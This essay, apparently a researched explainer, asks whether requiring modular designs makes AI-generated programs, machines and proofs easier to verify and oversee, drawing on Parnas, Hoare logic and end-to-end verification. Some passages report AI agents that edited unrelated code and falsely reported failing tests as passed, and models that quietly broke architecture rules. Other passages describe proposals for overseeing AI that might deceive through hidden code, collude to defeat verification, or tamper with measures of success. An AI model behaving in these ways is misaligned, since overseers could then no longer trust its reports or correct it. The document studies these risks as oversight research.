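# Does requiring modular designs make AI-generated artifacts easier to verify and oversee?

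## Modules, interfaces and what it means to check a design

Modular design means building something from separate parts that affect one another only in a few stated ways. AI systems now produce programs, circuits, proofs and machine designs faster than people can read them. One proposed remedy is to require AI systems to produce modular designs, so that people can check them piece by piece. Whether this works depends on what kind of checking people have in mind and how strictly they enforce the requirement.

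*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, translated the program Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel over 11 days to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. The finished change added just over a million lines, and Sumner had to decide whether to accept it.

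Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million assertions about how the program behaves, and on further copies of Claude whose only task was to find faults in what the first copies had written. Sumner also read much of the new code side by side with the old, and accepted the change once every test passed on every platform. The change caused 19 known regressions, where something that used to work stopped working, and the team has since fixed them all. One arose because Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, while Rust removes debug assertions from the released build. A function call that Bun's development server needed was inside a debug assertion, so it was removed too, although the old and new lines look almost the same.

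Gergely writes in an outside account, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, that the method needed an extremely robust set of tests and an engineer who knew the code very well. Much of what AI systems write is new, with no older version to compare against and only the tests that somebody thought to write. A person deciding whether to accept such a program has to learn more from the program itself, so it matters how its parts fit together.

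### Parts and the connections between them

A module is a part of a design with many connections inside it and few to the rest of the design. An interface is the stated set of ways one module may affect another. Both ideas are much older than AI coding.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used a building to explain what he called near decomposability. The building's outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon wrote the rate of heat flow from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j*, per degree of difference, as *r*ᵢⱼ. This number is large within a room, small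 across a room wall and zero where two cubicles share no wall. In a square table that lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal. Each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building's temperature over the long run. Simon added that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many natural ones are.

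Simon's better-known illustration concerns two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption, whereas Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus then finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million, while Hora finishes a group with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete but loses far less work at each interruption, and Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. This argument about building gives a reason to expect modules in things that grew or were assembled, but it doesn't establish whether the finished watch keeps time.

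The walls in Simon's building are already there, but a designer has to decide where to divide a system. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing one small program, which makes an index from lines of text. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until it has every rotation, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. "Theory of games" therefore also appears as "of games Theory" and "games Theory of", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

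The conventional division gives each step of the work (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) its own module. Engineers draw such a division as a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part. A mark in row *i* and column *j* means that part *i* depends on part *j* (TIM Review, 2009). The matrix below follows Parnas's description but omits a small module that runs the others in order. In it, "format" means that the module in the row depends on how the module in the column lays out its data in memory.

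| Division by steps | Input | Shifter | Alphabetizer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | | | |
| Shifter | format | – | | |
| Alphabetizer | format | format | – | |
| Output | format | format | format | – |

Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and each module hides one of these decisions from the rest. A new module, line storage, holds the text. The other modules can access the text only by calling named functions.

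| Division by hidden decisions | Line storage | Input | Shifter | Alphabetizer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line storage | – | | | | |
| Input | calls | – | | | |
| Shifter | calls | | – | | |
| Alphabetizer | | | calls | – | |
| Output | | | calls | calls | – |

The number of marks falls only from six to five, but much less knowledge crosses each boundary. Parnas traced how far later design changes would spread. A new way of packing characters into memory would require changes to every module in the division by steps, but only to line storage in the other. Storing the rotations themselves instead of an index to them would affect three modules in the division by steps and one in the other. A new input format would affect one module in either division. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, later modelled the same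 program using design structure matrices and a technique for valuing options. Their results agreed with Parnas's conclusions, but this adds little independent support because they were trying out the technique on a known case.

A contract states what a module may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. In the same program, line storage has a function CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r* if the caller obeys certain restrictions; otherwise, control passes to an error routine. Coupling is the degree to which a change or fault in one part affects another, and it is high throughout the division by steps. Hidden coupling is an influence that no interface states. For instance, the conventional output module works only if the alphabetizer has already finished the whole list. If nobody has written that down, a programmer who makes the alphabetizer work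 on demand will break the output module without editing it. In an integrated design, the parts share functions as well as depending closely on one another, as they would if a single routine read, rotated and sorted the lines in one shared table.

Parnas also pointed out that the two versions of the program might be identical once assembled into running code. *Encapsulation theory fundamentals* (2008) infers that hiding decisions in this way benefits humans, not computers, and so treats it as a property of source code. No test of the finished program's output can therefore reveal which division its programmers chose. This means that modularity in software can help only a checker who reads the source or tests the parts separately. In physical machines, by contrast, the parts stay separate or joined during operation.

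### Three aims of checking

Modules were mainly proposed for reasons other than checking. Parnas listed the expected benefits as shorter development time, flexibility and comprehensibility. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three purposes: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. A 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes did say that programmers could test each module independently and trace errors to particular modules. But "checking" covers several aims, and evidence that modules serve one of them doesn't show whether they serve the others.

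One aim is verification: showing that an artifact meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Here modules have a clear mathematical advantage in some cases. A fault inside a program shows up in an ordinary test only if it survives all the later processing and reaches the output. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, analyse a chain of *n* stages, each of which reads one new bit, combines it with one bit from the stage before and passes one bit on:

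*z*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ₋₁), with *z*₀ = 0.

Each stage *h*ᵢ has only four possible combinations of inputs, so 4*n* tests of individual stages are enough to verify the whole chain. A tester who sees only the final bit may need to try all 2ⁿ possible inputs to be certain. For 20 stages, that is 80 tests against 1,048,576. The larger figure is a worst case, in which each faulty program goes wrong on a single input. The 80 tests are enough only because the chain is so simple that correct stages guarantee a correct whole. In general, as Golatkar and colleagues also show, parts that each behave acceptably may still combine badly, and checking the design then requires further tests of the combination or fuller contracts.

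A different aim is to show that the specification itself is right. Another of Bun's regressions shows why this is difficult. When the old code read text that should have come in pairs of bytes, it ignored a stray byte at the end, but the new code crashed. The tests had passed, so evidently none of them covered this case, and the team restored the old behaviour. Somebody still has to judge whether users want the stray byte dropped. Requiring a contract for that function might have helped by making the team consider the question, but even a precise contract can specify the wrong behaviour.

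Some requirements also depend on more than one module. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) gives the example of a social media program with one module for passwords and another for posts. The password module alone can guarantee that a login succeeds only with the right password. But the rule that only a post's author may delete it involves both modules and how they connect, so a reviewer who studied each module separately could approve both without checking whether the program obeys that rule.

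The remaining aim is oversight, which means that people can understand the artifact, correct it, and question or refuse what an AI system produces. Meng and Jackson argue that AI-written code makes modularity newly important, but they add that modules may correspond only weakly to what users see a program do, a problem they call illegibility. They propose independent modules that never call one another and are connected by separate short rules. For example, one rule deletes a post when a moderator rejects it, and another deletes a post's comments when the post disappears. A person who dislikes some behaviour can look for the rule that causes it, and the program records which action set off which. Meng and Jackson tried this on only one small blogging application, and Parnas called his own claim that the second division is easier to understand a "subjective judgment". In the Bun case, understanding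 came instead from familiarity with the old program. The Rust code mirrored the Zig code so closely that, by Sumner's account, anyone who knew the Zig version could follow the new one.

### Advice, checks and enforced boundaries

A customer, a company's own rules or a law may require an AI system to produce modular designs. Any of these requirements can be more or less strict.

The weakest form of a modularity requirement is an instruction in the system's prompt. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave six models the same plan for a small task-management program, in five formats ranging from plain prose to typed contracts. One rule required the program's services to send messages through a shared channel instead of calling each other directly. This made comment notifications awkward, because they must reach the person assigned to the task, but the comment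 service can't call the task service to find out who that is. According to notes by the model that graded the results, some programs written from the prose plan quietly broke a rule to get around this.

A check is stronger than a written rule because it rejects a design that breaks the rule. Sumner considered a style guide for preventing memory faults in Bun but preferred a language whose compiler rejects many of them, because "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide." The compiler also came to enforce some of Bun's internal boundaries. Sumner split Bun, which had been a single unit, into about 100 separately compiled packages that may not depend on one another in a circle. Removing the circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies of Claude then worked through. Sumner's aim was faster compilation, not easier review. Canedo cites work on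 a system called CodeSpec, where the pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8% when the AI system received results from executable architecture rules as it worked, against 43.8% when the rules were text. However, a check catches only what its rule describes. In Canedo's experiment, an automated scan of which files import which found no violations in the group of prose-based programs where the grading model had noted some.

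The strongest module boundaries physically or technically prevent one part from affecting another, such as separate memory for two programs or separate power supplies for two circuits. Some of Bun's tests used so much of the computer's resources that Sumner had the operating system cap their memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. An enforced boundary blocks the influences its builders thought of, but hidden coupling can remain through anything the parts still share.

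Strictly enforcing module boundaries also does not ensure that they are in the right places. Parnas's division by steps has separate modules with well-defined interfaces, so it would pass any check that required only those features. A numerical modularity index, which summarizes how cleanly a design divides into modules, likewise depends on which connections someone chose to count.

### Four views

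Supporters of requiring modular designs argue that reviewers can check small parts one at a time when nobody could check the whole. Others would have AI systems supply a formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the complete artifact meets its specification, so that people would not need to be able to read its internals. Critics of relying on modules reply that serious faults tend to arise from interactions between modules, so reviewers who check each module separately will miss them. Some engineers would not restrict the design at all, because end-to-end optimisation, which searches for the best-scoring whole without requiring internal divisions, can find integrated designs that outperform modular ones.

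## The case for requiring modules: people can check one part at a time

### Fewer pairs to inspect

Suppose an AI system designs a machine with 40 parts, any of which might affect any other. A reviewer must then consider 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of parts.

Suppose the customer requires five modules of eight parts each. Each module contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so the five contain 140. The modules form another 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the reviewer checks each at the interface. That makes 150 checks, about a fifth of the original number. The reduction is greater for larger designs, as long as the modules stay small. A machine of 400 parts has 79,800 pairs, but if it is divided into fifty modules of eight parts, the reviewer makes only 1,400 checks inside modules and 1,225 between them, about a thirtieth as many.

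In the smaller machine, nobody individually inspects the 640 pairs of parts that are in different modules. Skipping them is safe only if the modules affect each other solely through their interfaces. If one in a hundred of those pairs had a hidden coupling, the reviewer would miss about six couplings.

Wider interfaces also reduce the saving. If each module exposes two of its eight parts to the others, each pair of modules has four pairs of parts to check, so there are 40 checks between modules instead of 10. If each module exposes all eight parts, the number returns to the full 640. The count also treats every check as equally hard and leaves out faults that involve three parts at once. It therefore supports requiring modules only if their interfaces are narrow and hold in practice.

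### How a contract stands in for the code

A reviewer who reads only one module still needs to know what the others do. A contract supplies that knowledge, and the logic behind it goes back to a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

and means that if condition P holds when the code C starts, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is true, because adding one to a number that is at least zero gives a number that is at least one. Triples also chain together: from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, it follows that {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.

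Two short functions show how this helps a reviewer. The first, *sort*, takes a list of numbers *a* and returns a list *s*:

- Precondition: *a* is a finite list of numbers.
- Postcondition: *s* is in ascending order, *s* contains the same numbers as *a*, and *a* is unchanged.

The second function, *median*, finds a middle value *m*:

- Precondition: *a* is a list of *n* numbers, and *n* is odd.
- Postcondition: at least half of the numbers in *a* are no greater than *m*, at least half are no less than *m*, and *a* is unchanged.

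The code of *median* has two steps. It calls *sort* on *a*, then takes the number at position (*n* + 1)/2 in *s*. Given the list 7, 1, 4, it gets back 1, 4, 7 and takes the second number, 4. A reviewer can show that it works for every list of odd length without opening *sort*:

1. *sort* requires a finite list, and *a* is one, so *median* may call it.
2. The list *s* contains the same numbers as *a*, so it also has *n* entries. Because *n* is odd, (*n* + 1)/2 is a whole number between 1 and *n*, and that position exists.
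3. Because *s* is in ascending order, the (*n* + 1)/2 entries up to that position are no greater than *m*, and the (*n* + 1)/2 entries from that position onwards are no less. Both counts are more than half of *n*, and they hold for *a* too, which has the same numbers.
4. *sort* leaves *a* unchanged, and the second step only reads *s*.

The contract has to be complete for this to work. If it required only that *s* be in ascending order, a faulty *sort* that always returned three zeros would satisfy it, but the reviewer would be unable to complete step 2 and would notice that something was missing. The contract also has to say that *sort* leaves *a* unchanged. Otherwise, *sort* could rearrange the original list, and *median* would still give the right answer. But if the list held daily temperatures, another function that plotted them by date would draw the wrong graph. Clauses about what a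 module must not change make it safe to skip most of the 640 pairs.

In a Hoare triple, the postcondition applies only if the code finishes, so a *sort* that never finishes still satisfies its contract. A reviewer who cares about speed or memory needs further clauses. These lengthen the contract, and the method saves work only while contracts stay much shorter than the code behind them. Sorting meets this condition, since a fast routine can run to hundreds of lines while its contract fits in a sentence.

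Researchers have begun using AI systems to write such contracts. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) trains a language model to produce preconditions, postconditions and invariants (conditions that must stay true throughout). Each clause pairs an expression that a computer can evaluate with a description in ordinary language, so a person can read what the computer will check. A separate step looks for clauses that omit or misstate something in the task and repairs them before another model writes any code.

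Other contracts cover less. In *AECP* (2026), several AI agents working on one program share a contract for each module. It records what the module is for, what it depends on and how other modules should call it. The sample contract shows that a function returns true or false, but not which inputs make it return true. That is enough to fit modules together, but not enough for a reviewer to carry out a proof like the one for *median*.

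*Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes contracts that a computer tests while the program runs from logical contracts that need a program verifier, a tool that checks a proof without running the program. A running check can catch a bad result only on the inputs that occur, whereas a proof covers every input that the precondition allows. In *VeriStruct* (2025), an AI system writes both the contracts and the proof steps for modules that store data. Where possible, it first describes the stored data as a mathematical sequence, set or map. The contract can then specify, for instance, that an item is now in the set without mentioning where the item sits in memory, which applies Parnas's advice about hiding decisions to proofs.

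### Modules that depend on each other

The *median* example is easy because one function calls another and waits for the answer. Many modules run at the same time and keep affecting each other, so conditions before and after a single call are not enough. The assume-guarantee rule handles the simplest case. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that module M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. Then:

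from ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, it follows that ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

The symbol ∥ means the two modules run together, and "true" means no assumption is needed. Suppose M₁ is a sensor that draws at most 1 amp as long as its supply stays at or below 5 volts, and M₂ is a power supply that never exceeds 5 volts, whatever is attached to it. Together they guarantee that the sensor draws at most 1 amp. One reviewer can check the sensor and another the power supply, and a third person only has to check that the power supply's guarantee matches the sensor's assumption.

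The reasoning fails if the assumptions are circular. Suppose the power supply is guaranteed to stay at or below 5 volts only while the sensor draws at most 1 amp, and the sensor is guaranteed to draw at most 1 amp only while the supply stays at or below 5 volts. The pair could run at 9 volts and 2 amps without breaking either contract, because each contract applies only when its assumption is true, and both assumptions would be false. Two reviewers could correctly approve the two modules and still have no guarantee about the machine.

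Engineers can often repair this argument by reasoning one step at a time. They show that both limits hold when the machine starts, and that each module stays within its limit at the next step if the other has stayed within its own limit so far. Neither module can then be the first to break its limit, and they can't both break their limits at the same step, so both limits always hold. This repair works for guarantees that something bad will never happen, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two programs are each required to send a message once they have received one from the other, both can wait forever without violating that requirement.

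In the 40-part machine, reviewers would find such circles only by checking the ten pairs of modules, or by checking loops through three or more modules. A rule can prevent some circles, as when the Rust compiler rejected circular dependencies among Bun's packages. But that rule covers references between packages' code, and two programs can wait for each other's messages even if neither refers to the other's code.

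### Who proposes this for AI systems

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) comes closest to proposing a strict requirement. It recommends "constraining both humans and AI agents to assemble software from certified modules." People, with help from automated analysis, would review each module's security, record where it came from and attach an explicit contract. An AI system could then combine the modules only in ways their contracts allow. One careful review would serve every program that used the module. Enyedi cites a precedent in Azure Verified Modules, Microsoft's collection of tested building blocks for setting up cloud services, but presents no trial of the new scheme.

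In arguing that people should certify modules, Enyedi cites an attack on XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools. The attacker spent a long time earning the trust of the project's volunteers, then added hidden code that could let outsiders into computers through their remote-login program. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu operating systems depended on XZ. A compression tool's interface gives users no reason to expect it to affect logins, so a contract that nobody checks against the code doesn't protect them from a dishonest author. The same concern applies to modules from an AI system that might have reasons to hide something.

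*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (Barstad, 2022) starts from that possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Barstad imagines people who have such a system but can't trust it, so they ask it for a specialized, transparent and verifiable program that produces answers, rather than for the answers themselves. Someone who wants good chess moves, for instance, would ask for a program that searches for them. People could read this program more easily than they could understand the AGI, and could test it on positions where they already know the best move.

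In this plan, modules are small enough to leave little room for unexplained contents. A calculator with special circuitry for adding 237 and 418, for example, would be suspicious. Several AI systems, and people where possible, could also write the same module separately so that reviewers could compare the results. That would be difficult without a contract, because independent authors need a common statement of what to build. A commenter on the post replied that an AGI might write code that appears to do one thing but does another, and that finding the right specification is among the hardest parts of formal verification. Comparing versions helps expose deceptive code as long as the authors don't make the same mistakes or cooperate in a deception. It does little about a bad specification, since every version could follow it faithfully.

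*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, gives a more general reason for wanting parts that people understand. It contrasts judging a system by how well its results score (supervising outcomes) with judging whether each step is the right thing to do (supervising process). In one of its examples, engineers could not launch hundreds of telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope and keep the design that performed best. They expected the telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood and "it is built out of well-understood modules." Programmers likewise reason about what each function does and how the functions combine.

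Ought sees two advantages in supervising an AI system's process. It works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late or cost too much to observe. It also removes the final score that the system could raise by undesirable means, such as tampering with the instruments that measure success. The second advantage depends on people, or systems they understand, having good reasons to believe that every component does its job. If they accept a component only because it passed a test, the incentive to game the test returns inside that component.

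Dividing a system into named parts does not guarantee this kind of understanding. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one neural network that represents the current position, another that predicts how it will change and a third that evaluates it. Training adjusted all three together to improve the program's results, so the network that seems to model the game need not contain a model that makes sense to a person. Ought expects designers of any modular system to face similar pressure to adjust all the parts together, since doing so can almost always raise a given score.

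One possible defence, similar to a modularity requirement, is for part of the system to review every proposed change and reject any that would improve the overall score but leave a component without a clear, separate role. Ought admits that this assumes a fairly clear distinction between components that have such a role and components that don't. Anyone writing a modularity requirement for AI-generated designs would have to make the same distinction.

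In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies the idea of separate roles to AI systems themselves, arguing that highly capable AI could consist of many services rather than one general-purpose agent pursuing its own goals. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines these services as delivering bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. An engineering design service, for example, would turn a conversation with a customer into a formal specification, then repeatedly propose, simulate and score designs. Other services would screen the best designs before anyone built them. People could read the specification before any design existed, and could ask a competing service to criticize the result.

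Drexler writes that dividing large functions into smaller ones has been "essential to making systems comprehensible, implementable, and maintainable." But his argument is partly a prediction that AI developers will follow ordinary engineering practice, and he calls the degree of integration "a matter of convenience" that depends partly on how much designers value modularity for isolating faults. Developers can also limit the information and resources an AI service receives, so its internals don't need to be readable. The argument therefore supports firm boundaries around AI components more clearly than it supports a rule about how finely to divide the artifacts they design.

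Hollander (2025), an engineer who led the creation of three verification standards, puts the most important boundary between the AI system and its product. Under the verification and validation (V&V) method, people would tell an AGI to "Build and verify a machine-for-X" rather than do X itself, according to *The V&V method* (2025), a summary on the blog of the verification company Foretellix. A self-driving car is one such machine. It can't redesign itself, and every new version has to go through verification again.

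To verify the machine, AI systems and people simulate it in many scenarios and track which kinds of situation they have covered. They also produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough to use. Other AI systems criticize the safety case, and people can audit it. People then decide whether to deploy the machine. Hollander argues that because anyone can easily request another simulation, a deceptive AI system would always risk being exposed.

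Hollander acknowledges that the method works only if the AGI follows the procedure and accepts a human veto, and that collusion among the AI systems that design, verify and criticize the machine could defeat it. The method also tests the machine as a whole and does not require modules inside it. Like the other proposals, though, it requires a bounded thing that people can examine before they use it. Foretellix's summary suggests that people may decide not to attempt a task if the machine can't be separated from the AGI. Any strict modularity requirement would also sometimes force people to forgo a task.

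### Blame, replacement and shared review

Contracts also help people find the source of a failure. Suppose *median* returns a wrong value. If it passed *sort* something other than a finite list of numbers, the fault lies in *median* or in whatever called it. If it passed *sort* a proper list and got one back in the wrong order, the fault lies in *sort*. If every function met its contract and the answer is still not what the user wanted, somebody has to change a contract. An investigator can often tell which case applies by recording what the two functions passed to each other, without reading either function.

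Module boundaries also make stray changes easier to see. *Re-opening open-source science through AI assisted development* (2025) reports that developers began splitting problems into small modules partly because AI agents forgot details in larger ones. The agents also occasionally altered code unrelated to the request, and sometimes reported that tests had passed when they had failed. If a developer asks for a change to one module and the agent edits another, the developer can see from the list of changed files that the edit may be unrelated. The developers still ran integration tests after connecting the modules to the main program.

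A bad module should also be easy to replace, because the change stays inside it, as in Parnas's second division. Likewise, the proof of *median* remains valid with any new *sort* that satisfies the old contract. But somebody still has to make the replacement. Enyedi cites measurements showing that attackers were still looking for unrepaired copies of Log4j, a widely used module for recording events in programs, years after the discovery of a serious flaw in 2021.

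Finally, modules let several people share a review. An electrical engineer can examine a machine's power supply while a software engineer examines its controller, and neither has to master the other's field. Developers like the idea. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to rate guidelines for working with AI. One guideline advises developers to demand AI output in self-contained, reviewable pieces and to divide the pieces among team members where that helps. Of those who gave a definite answer, 98% called it relevant to their work and 92% wanted to adopt it. The survey did not test whether developers find more faults this way. In the 40-part machine, five specialists could each take one module and its 28 pairs, but the team would still have to assign someone to the ten pairs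 between modules.

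## The case for proving the whole instead: the inside need not be readable

Formally verifying the whole machine would cover the ten pairs between modules along with everything else. Some researchers conclude that people should control only the specification around an artifact and let AI systems build the inside in any way that a computer can prove correct. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who has helped build several systems of this kind, sets out this argument in detail in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026).

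### How the middle specifications drop out

A proof about a program covers only the program. The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, could have a bug that changes what the program does, and so could the processor that runs the machine code. One could question every lower level in the same way, down to quantum mechanics. End-to-end verification means choosing a level at which to stop and proving everything above it as a unit.

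Several specifications connect the layers of such a stack. At the top, the application's specification describes what users want. Below it, the programming language's definition specifies what each program means, and both programmers and compiler writers rely on it. Compiler writers and processor designers rely in the same way on the machine language's definition. At the bottom, the definition of a hardware-description language specifies how a circuit behaves.

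Each added layer of specification seems to add risk, because an error in a middle specification could invalidate the whole proof. Middle specifications are also often far longer than the one at the top. The definition of a popular programming language can fill a book, while the specification of a small but important program may fit on a page.

A little notation shows why Chlipala disagrees. Let A be the set of acceptable behaviours. Let L(*p*) be the behaviours that the language definition allows for program *p*, M(*c*) those that the machine-language definition allows for the compiled code *c*, and H(*k*, *c*) those that the hardware definition allows when circuit *k* runs *c*. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Engineers then prove three statements:

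- The program is correct: L(*p*) ⊆ A.
- The compiler adds no new behaviour: M(*c*) ⊆ L(*p*).
- The processor adds none either: H(*k*, *c*) ⊆ M(*c*).

It follows that H(*k*, *c*) ⊆ A. L and M are only lemmas, so they do not appear in this conclusion, just as the condition R disappears when two Hoare triples are chained. The second proof fails if L guarantees more than the compiler delivers, and the first fails if L guarantees too little for the program to rely on. If all three proofs succeed, the conclusion holds despite any mistakes left in L and M, so an auditor needs to read only the top and bottom specifications.

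Verifying more of a system can leave people with less to read. Someone who verifies only a program must trust the book-length definition of its language. Verifying the compiler and processor too lets them ignore the language definition, but they must then trust the hardware definition, so how much reading this avoids depends on how simple the hardware definition is.

### Reading the 101st element

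Chlipala's example of a dangerous disagreement is a program that tries to read the 101st element of a 100-element sequence. In C and related languages this is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything with a program that does it. The rule exists because compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, and no compiler can work out in general whether a program will break the rule.

Suppose a program reads the element at a user-requested position in a 100-element array, then refuses the request if the position is above 100. Its programmers proved it safe by assuming that reading the 101st element returns a harmless default value. The compiler uses the definition that allows such a read to do anything, so it can treat any position that has been read as at most 100 and delete the check. A user who asks for position 101 may then receive whatever lies next in memory, such as part of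 a password.

Each proof is correct by its own definition, and two reviewers who checked them separately would approve both. Call the programmers' definition L₁ and the compiler authors' definition L₂. The proofs establish L₁(*p*) ⊆ A and M(*c*) ⊆ L₂(*p*), but together they do not establish M(*c*) ⊆ A, because L₂(*p*) includes behaviours that L₁(*p*) excludes. A joint proof must use one definition for both. With L₁, the compiler's proof fails because deleting the check changes what the program does, and with L₂, the program's proof fails at the read. The programmers would have to move the check ahead of the read, and the joint proof would then succeed.

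Chlipala wants all the proofs in one proof system for this reason. Engineers often verify different layers with different tools, so they have to write the same specification twice, in two languages, and the two versions may not match exactly.

### From a lightbulb to a factory

Erbsen, Gruetter, Chlipala and colleagues built a complete stack of this kind, described in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). The stack controls a lightbulb over an internet connection. Its application, device drivers, compiler and processor form one mathematical object inside Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). Earlier projects had simplified the task, for instance by inventing new instruction sets for their processors. According to the summary of a talk at the programming-languages conference PLDI, the team separately replaced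 the hardware and the software with implementations inside Coq and showed that each worked with its mainstream counterpart.

A later project, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), verified the software of a garage-door opener that obeys only the holder of a cryptographic key. The project deliberately used quite different languages and verification tools for different parts. None of that variety appears in the final theorem, which contains no programming language except machine language. A reader does not have to trust any compiler or verification tool except Coq's proof-checking kernel.

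Both devices are very simple, and the lightbulb proof covers only the digital parts. It does not rule out a fire started by the switch attached to the bulb.

Chlipala extends the argument to an imaginary walled factory that runs without people. Its outer specification describes the goods it must produce and the harms it must avoid, such as toxic emissions through the walls. The machines inside follow fixed paths with easily detected markers, so they may not need vision or human language. The software could be in languages that no person understands, and could even rewrite itself, provided that a proof shows it still meets the specification. Several factories could also combine into one, which would leave people less to read if the finished product has a simpler specification than its components.

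Nobody has built or verified such a factory, and Chlipala accepts that describing the physics accurately enough would be hard. The idea also depends on a boundary, since from outside the factory is a single large module with a strictly enforced interface. Chlipala rejects only the need for readable parts inside it.

### Modules for the prover

Chlipala also concedes that end-to-end proofs usually take the least effort when engineers do them modularly. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues describe the modular structure of the lightbulb proof as a key challenge, because they wanted to change or extend one component without revisiting the others. In *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer, Chlipala and colleagues likewise anticipate large verified systems built from smaller verified components that many projects share.

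Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give a mathematical reason for splitting a proof into parts. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length *n*, finding one proof of length 2*n* means searching 2²ⁿ candidates, while finding two proofs of length *n* means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about 1.1 trillion candidates against 2.1 million. The calculation assumes that someone has already found a good intermediate statement at which to split the proof, and finding one can be the hardest part.

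Supporters of readable modules and supporters of whole-system proofs both expect AI-generated designs to have modules, but they disagree about whether people need to read the modules' contracts. An AI system might divide a design in ways that make a proof short but that no engineer would recognize, and a rule requiring readable modules would forbid those divisions.

### Certified but not yet understood

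A mathematical result from November 2026 illustrates the difference between knowing that something is correct and understanding it. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials in variables that are each 0 or 1. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. Suppose the value always lies between 0 and 1, with variance *v*, and no term multiplies more than *d* variables. The conjecture states that some variable then has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many variables there are. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

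The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced its proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof two days after the announcement. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that he believed it anyway because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through it and understood it.

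The certificate would have been just as good if nobody had read the proof, and understanding the proof took separate work. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's public models to help them reorganize the argument around four main steps and explain how each relates to earlier mathematics. In effect, they produced a more modular proof for human readers. Their version gives a weaker bound than the original because they did not optimize the numbers, which kept the main ideas clear.

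Many other AI-written proofs have only the certificate. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that some had Lean certificates but that people had understood almost none of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. A month later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and reading it at one line per second without stopping would take 201 days.

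Certificates are especially useful for famous conjectures because mathematicians have examined the statements for years and will never need to change them. A new program or machine usually has a new specification, and its owners will probably want to change it.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

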